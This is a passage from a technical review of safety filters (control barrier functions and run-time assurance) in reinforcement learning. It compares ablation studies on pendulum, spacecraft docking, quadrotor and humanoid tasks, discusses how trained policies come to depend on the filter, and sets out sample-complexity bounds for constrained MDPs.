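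Researchers can also fix their pass criteria before they see any results. *ParallelCBF* (Ma, Yang and Lu, 2026) presents software for doing this when training with barrier-function filters. The software stores the researcher's criteria with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. In one example, a policy for avoiding obstacles had a low training error but failed the test specified in advance, so the software stopped the remaining training stages. The first release covers only a simple two-dimensional task and contains no substantial learning algorithm, so it is more a proposal for good practice than evidence that the practice is spreading.

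The same paper shows how small trials can mislead. Ma and colleagues used a trial of 1,000 episodes to predict how often their controller would succeed in a run of 50,000. For scenes with several obstacles, they predicted 40% and observed 44.6%, which they describe as a difference of more than ten standard deviations. That calculation treats the prediction as exact. If the trial had the same mix of scenes as the full run, only about 260 of its episodes had several obstacles, and the prediction had a standard error of about three percentage points. The difference would then be about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

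### What a decisive re-run of RL-CBF would report

A decisive re-run would start with the original task, with its one-radian limit and strong motor, and count every step outside the safe set from the first training episode onwards. Nobody can judge the original claim without that count. Hamilton's weaker motor and narrower limit should come only after that, one at a time, to show which of them causes failures. Some runs should also use a nominal model with the pendulum's mass and length set too low.

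Every method should start its episodes from the same positions. The comparison needs at least one method that accounts for the limit, such as DDPG with a Lagrange multiplier. The finished RL-CBF controller should be tested in three forms, which are the complete controller, the controller without its filter, and the controller without both the filter and the second network. The report should also include how often the filter changed an action and how much slack it used. A violation with zero slack would mean that the model or its confidence interval was wrong, whereas a violation with a lot of slack would suggest that the motor or the choice of barrier function was the cause.

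The pendulum is simple enough to do this with a proper number of seeds. If a method had no failures across 59 seeds and 3,000 test runs of each finished controller, it would probably fail on fewer than one seed in 20, and each of its controllers would probably fail in fewer than about one run in 1,000. If training takes as long as it did for Hamilton, the experiment would take about 47 million steps per method, less than a tenth of a single training run in CRAX, although RL-CBF also has to solve a quadratic program at every step. The results should give the average and the worst episode for each seed, and the researchers should publish their definition of a failure before the first run.

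## Whether safety filters speed up learning

Besides protecting the system, a safety filter might help a policy learn from less interaction. RL-CBF's learning curves seemed to show this, but Hamilton's re-run suggested that easier starting positions could explain much of the advantage. SAC-RCBF's curves can't resolve the question because they include only filtered methods.

### Four possible explanations

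A filter keeps the learner out of some states, which leaves less to learn. The pendulum's one-radian limit covers only 32% of the circle, and a policy confined to that range never has to learn to swing up from the bottom. The filter also uses a nominal model, which a plain policy-gradient method lacks. Filtered training often starts episodes in safe positions, where the task is easier.

Finally, the filter may do part of the control itself. In the RL-CBF pendulum test, the filter held the pendulum at one radian before the policy had learned anything. The penalty for leaning there is about 200 per episode, a tenth of the penalty for hanging straight down.

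| Possible explanation | Comparison that would isolate it | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| The learner visits fewer states | an unfiltered learner whose episodes end at the limit, against one whose episodes continue | only in passing |
| The learner benefits from a model | an unfiltered learner that gets the same model, for example through its reward | partly |
| Episodes start in easier states | the same learner with only the starting states changed | yes, on a simulated drone |
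| The filter does part of the control | the same trained policy with the filter on and off | yes, several times |

### 880 policies with and without a filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) criticise earlier comparisons more broadly in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. When they re-ran published studies with the original code, they found that some gave easier starting states only to the safe method, made the ordinary learner recover from situations such as crashes, or tuned only the safe method's settings. Once they corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They don't name the studies, so readers can't check these findings.

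In their own experiment, they trained 880 policies with PPO and SAC, using ten seeds for each of 88 combinations. They use "run-time assurance" to mean a safety filter that replaces unsafe actions. One task was the RL-CBF pendulum, with its one-radian limit and strong motor. In the other two, a spacecraft had to dock with another, in two dimensions and in three. It started 100 to 150 m away and had to arrive at no more than 0.2 m/s. Its speed limit depended on distance and was about 0.4 m/s at 100 m.

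Hamilton and colleagues compared filters that switch to a backup controller at the last moment, called simplex filters, with filters that make the smallest sufficient correction, as RL-CBF does. Each had an explicit version, with a safe set defined in advance, and an implicit version, which simulates the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the system safe. The pendulum tests used only the implicit simplex filter. All policies for a task started from the same range of states, and they tested each finished policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

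On the pendulum, PPO learned faster with the filter but ended at about the same level. Tested with the filter off, it averaged a return of 987.3 after ordinary training and 987.6 after filtered training, out of a possible 1,000. SAC benefited less. In two-dimensional docking, its learning curve was worse with the filter than without it unless training also penalised interventions. The paper lists a discount factor of zero for PPO on the pendulum. If that isn't a misprint, PPO optimised only the immediate reward, so its learning speed there is a poor guide to other tasks.

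The table shows docking with PPO and the explicit simplex filter. All the tests in it ran with the filter off.

| Training | 2D: docked | 2D: unsafe steps per episode | 3D: docked | 3D: unsafe steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 47% | 132 | 23% | 154 |
| Penalty for violations | 68% | 1.1 | 89% | 0.9 |
| Filter | 83% | 155 | 55% | 134 |
| Filter and penalty for interventions | 89% | 1.2 | 93% | 1.0 |
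| Filter, learning from corrected actions | 0% | 18 | 0% | 15 |

The penalty cut violations by a factor of about 100, with or without a filter. Training with the filter alone raised the share of successful dockings, but the resulting policies sped as much as before once the filter was turned off. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the reward matters more than safe exploration. Adding the filter to a penalty still raised the success rate by 21 percentage points in two dimensions and 4 in three. Visiting fewer states or having access to the model may have contributed to these gains, since neither easier starts nor help from the filter during the test can explain them.

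Policies trained with simplex filters reached high returns sooner than those trained with minimal-correction filters, which leave the policy less freedom. This is evidence against the idea that filters help by making the policy visit fewer states. Hamilton and colleagues think the policies trained with simplex filters did better because they gathered more varied data.

Some of the filters may also have protected the system poorly. The 2D policies trained with the explicit simplex filter and no penalty averaged a return of −22.5 even with the filter on. In the published reward function, only the penalty for excess speed could produce a return that low, so the filter evidently didn't prevent speeding.

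### Policies that depend on the filter

Testing the same policy with and without its filter shows how much the policy depends on it. When Hamilton and colleagues switched off the implicit simplex filter, PPO's success in two-dimensional docking fell from 92% to 34% for policies trained without a penalty, and from 73% to 46% for those trained with one. In three dimensions, policies trained with the penalty did slightly better without the filter. Dependence on the filter also varied between seeds of the same method.

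The penalty may have been too weak to prevent it. Each intervention reduced the reward by 0.001, so 200 interventions reduced it by 0.2, while docking added 1 and every step of speeding subtracted at least 0.1. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) contains a more extreme case. Its policies choose both the control signal and how long to wait before the next one. When the researchers fixed the waiting time, the filter intervened on 80.6% of pendulum steps, and the result was in effect a classical linear controller. Removing the filter from the full method worsened results on a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor. But that test also removed the penalty for interventions, so it doesn't show which of the two helped.

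### Easier starts on a simulated drone

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied the starting states separately from the other training changes. They trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. Their filter plans 20 steps ahead and accepts an action only if a safe route remains. They tested every combination of filtering actions, penalising corrections and starting only from states the filter could certify as safe, with five seeds for each combination.

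Safe starts significantly improved learning speed and final return. Filtering was mainly responsible for preventing violations during training. This supports Hamilton's suspicion about RL-CBF. However, the tests also began in certified states, so policies trained with safe starts had practised on episodes similar to those in the tests.

With all three changes, PPO needed 2.5 times less interaction than ordinary PPO to reach a return of 200. It reached 80% of its own final return ten times faster, so the speed-up depends heavily on the threshold. Compared with the fastest-learning version of PPO with a penalty for violations, the best speed-ups were 1.8 times and seven times.

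With the filter, each training step took five times as much computing time, so reaching 200 took about twice as long overall, despite needing fewer steps. That tradeoff is poor in a fast simulator but good on a real drone, where flights are expensive. In a slower, more realistic simulation, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues mention that ending episodes at the first violation kept the unfiltered learner from converging. Confining a learner to safe states is therefore not enough to speed up learning, and can even prevent it. However, they give no results for this test, and ending an episode early also takes away its remaining rewards.

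### CBF-RL and removing the filter after training

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, wanted policies that would no longer need the filter. CBF-RL filters actions during training and adds a penalty based on the barrier condition. In its navigation test, this extra reward is

100 × [ min(∇hᵀu + αh, 0) + exp(−‖u − u_safe‖²/0.25) − 1 ]

where u is the proposed velocity and u_safe the filtered one. Suppose the robot heads straight for an obstacle at 1.5 m/s when the filter permits 1 m/s. The terms in the brackets are −0.5 and −0.63, so the penalty is 113. A collision costs only 1, so the policy receives a strong warning long before it hits anything.

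The filter has a single linear constraint, so its correction can be computed with a simple formula, and training could run 4,096 environments in parallel. Yang and colleagues tested the policies in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
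| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Both methods with a filter converged faster in training. But once the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained with no safety measures. Its fast improvement in training therefore came largely from the filter controlling its actions.

The penalty-only policy gives partial evidence about the value of a model. Its reward included the barrier function and the filter's preferred action, but the filter never changed the policy's actions. It ended within 0.8 percentage points of the policy trained with both the penalty and the filter, a difference smaller than the sampling error of 1,000 tests. When training included random disturbances, the difference was larger (91.7% against 87.6%). Yang and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used, so this larger difference could come from one lucky or unlucky training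 run.

They then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it without a filter. The real robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs without seeing them. It managed steps 30 cm high, on which a policy trained without CBF-RL caught its feet and stumbled. These tests don't show how much the filter and the penalty each contributed. The safety theory covers only a point that moves at its commanded velocity, with an error that shrinks as the time step does, so it doesn't guarantee that a humanoid without a filter will avoid every obstacle.

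### Which action should get the credit

When the filter changes an action, the learning algorithm must attribute the result to either the proposed action or the filtered one. Suppose the policy draws the pendulum's torque from a normal distribution with mean 12 and standard deviation 0.5, and the filter reduces every proposal to 8.

The algorithm can store the proposed action with the reward and next state that the corrected action produced, which treats the filter as part of the environment. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO need this because their gradient formula assumes that the policy sampled the stored action. The drawback is that if the filter corrects 11 and 12 to 8, proposing any of the three has the same result. The policy then has no incentive to propose 8 itself and may come to depend on the filter.

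Storing the corrected action breaks PPO's formula. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (8 − 12)/0.25 = −16, eight times as large as for a proposal one standard deviation from the mean. If the estimated advantage is negative, the update moves the mean away from 8 and makes the next proposal even less safe. This probably explains why, in the table above, PPO never docked successfully when it learned from corrected actions. On the pendulum, the same design had an average return of 851 with the filter and 307 without it. Hamilton and colleagues instead blame a lack of exploration near the limit.

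SAC can learn from corrected actions, as SAC-RCBF does, because its critic can use any stored action. On the pendulum, SAC trained this way had a return of 984.5 when tested without the filter, as good as under any other design. But the critic then has no data on blocked actions and may overestimate their value. The docking results can't show how serious this is, because SAC almost never docked under any design. The docking reward's values had been chosen with PPO in mind.

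With a penalty, the algorithm can keep the proposed action and the policy still learns to avoid corrections. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtracted α times the squared size of the correction from the reward. In the pendulum example, the penalty would be 16α for a proposal of 12 and 9α for a proposal of 11, which would push the policy towards 8. Their drone results show how much the choice of α matters.

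| Penalty weight α | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The weight that gave the best flight with the filter produced a policy that was almost useless without it. A weight of 10 removed most of this dependence and reduced return only slightly, though results without the filter still varied widely. All the policies violated the constraints once the filter was removed, so a high return without it doesn't mean the filter is unnecessary.

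### What strict safety costs in theory

Theory gives reason to expect that safety makes learning slower. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, asked how many samples an algorithm needs to find a policy whose return is within ε of the best. Their CMDP has S states and A actions, and a simulator supplies a random next state for any state and action. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the answers are

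SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²) if the policy may exceed the budget by up to ε,

SA / ((1−γ)⁵ ζ² ε²) if it may not exceed the budget at all.

As before, ζ is the safest policy's margin below the budget. When small violations are allowed, the bound is the same as for a problem with no constraint, because the samples are used to estimate the transition probabilities, and the same estimates predict both return and cost. Once both predictions are accurate to within about ε, the algorithm needs no more samples.

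When no violations are allowed, the algorithm has to aim for a smaller budget so that errors in the predicted cost don't make it exceed the real budget. If it tightens the budget by Δ, it may have to follow the safest policy for a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes. With rewards between 0 and 1, this can reduce the return by up to Δ/(ζ(1−γ)). To keep that loss below ε, Δ can be at most εζ(1−γ), and the cost prediction has to be accurate to within Δ. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so the number of samples required grows by a factor of 1/(ζ(1−γ))².

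| Safe margin ζ | Largest tightening Δ | Samples, relative to allowing small violations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 5 | 0.05 | 400 times |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 40,000 times |

The table uses γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 and ignores constant factors. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can use substantially fewer samples on the hardest problems, so the extra samples aren't a weakness of their method.

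Later work extends the result. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, removed the simulator, so the algorithm has to reach states by acting. For episodes of H steps, it needs about SAH³/ε² episodes if small violations are allowed and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if they are not. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) applies the same tightening to several budgets at once. The factor 1/ζ² appears again in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which replaces the discounted total with a long-run average.

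### Why the bounds don't settle the question for filters

These bounds are on the number of samples needed to learn unknown transition probabilities. The proof that strict safety requires many samples uses a family of CMDPs whose transition probabilities differ only slightly, so an algorithm cannot tell them apart from a few samples. A filter with an accurate model already has the information that matters for safety. RL-CBF has a rough model, so it falls between these two cases.

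The theory's "zero violation" is also weaker than a filter's, because it limits only the expected cost of the policy the algorithm returns. During learning, Liu and colleagues' algorithm deliberately underestimates costs to encourage exploration, and its measure of total violation allows safe episodes to offset unsafe ones. The bounds also require a finite number of states, so they don't apply to the pendulum unless its angles and speeds are divided into a grid.

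A fixed filter that is always valid turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, with the filter as part of the environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that such a filter, if permissive enough, doesn't lower the best return a safe policy can achieve. The unconstrained bound then applies to the filtered system. This bound is proportional to the number of states, so a filter that excludes two thirds of them could reduce it to a third. The bound is for the hardest problems and doesn't predict the speed-up on any particular task.

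In the paper's experiments, SAC learned faster with a filter, but the gain was smaller when the robot had to reach goals than when it had to run in a circle. The paper leaves the effect of a filter on the rate of learning to future work.
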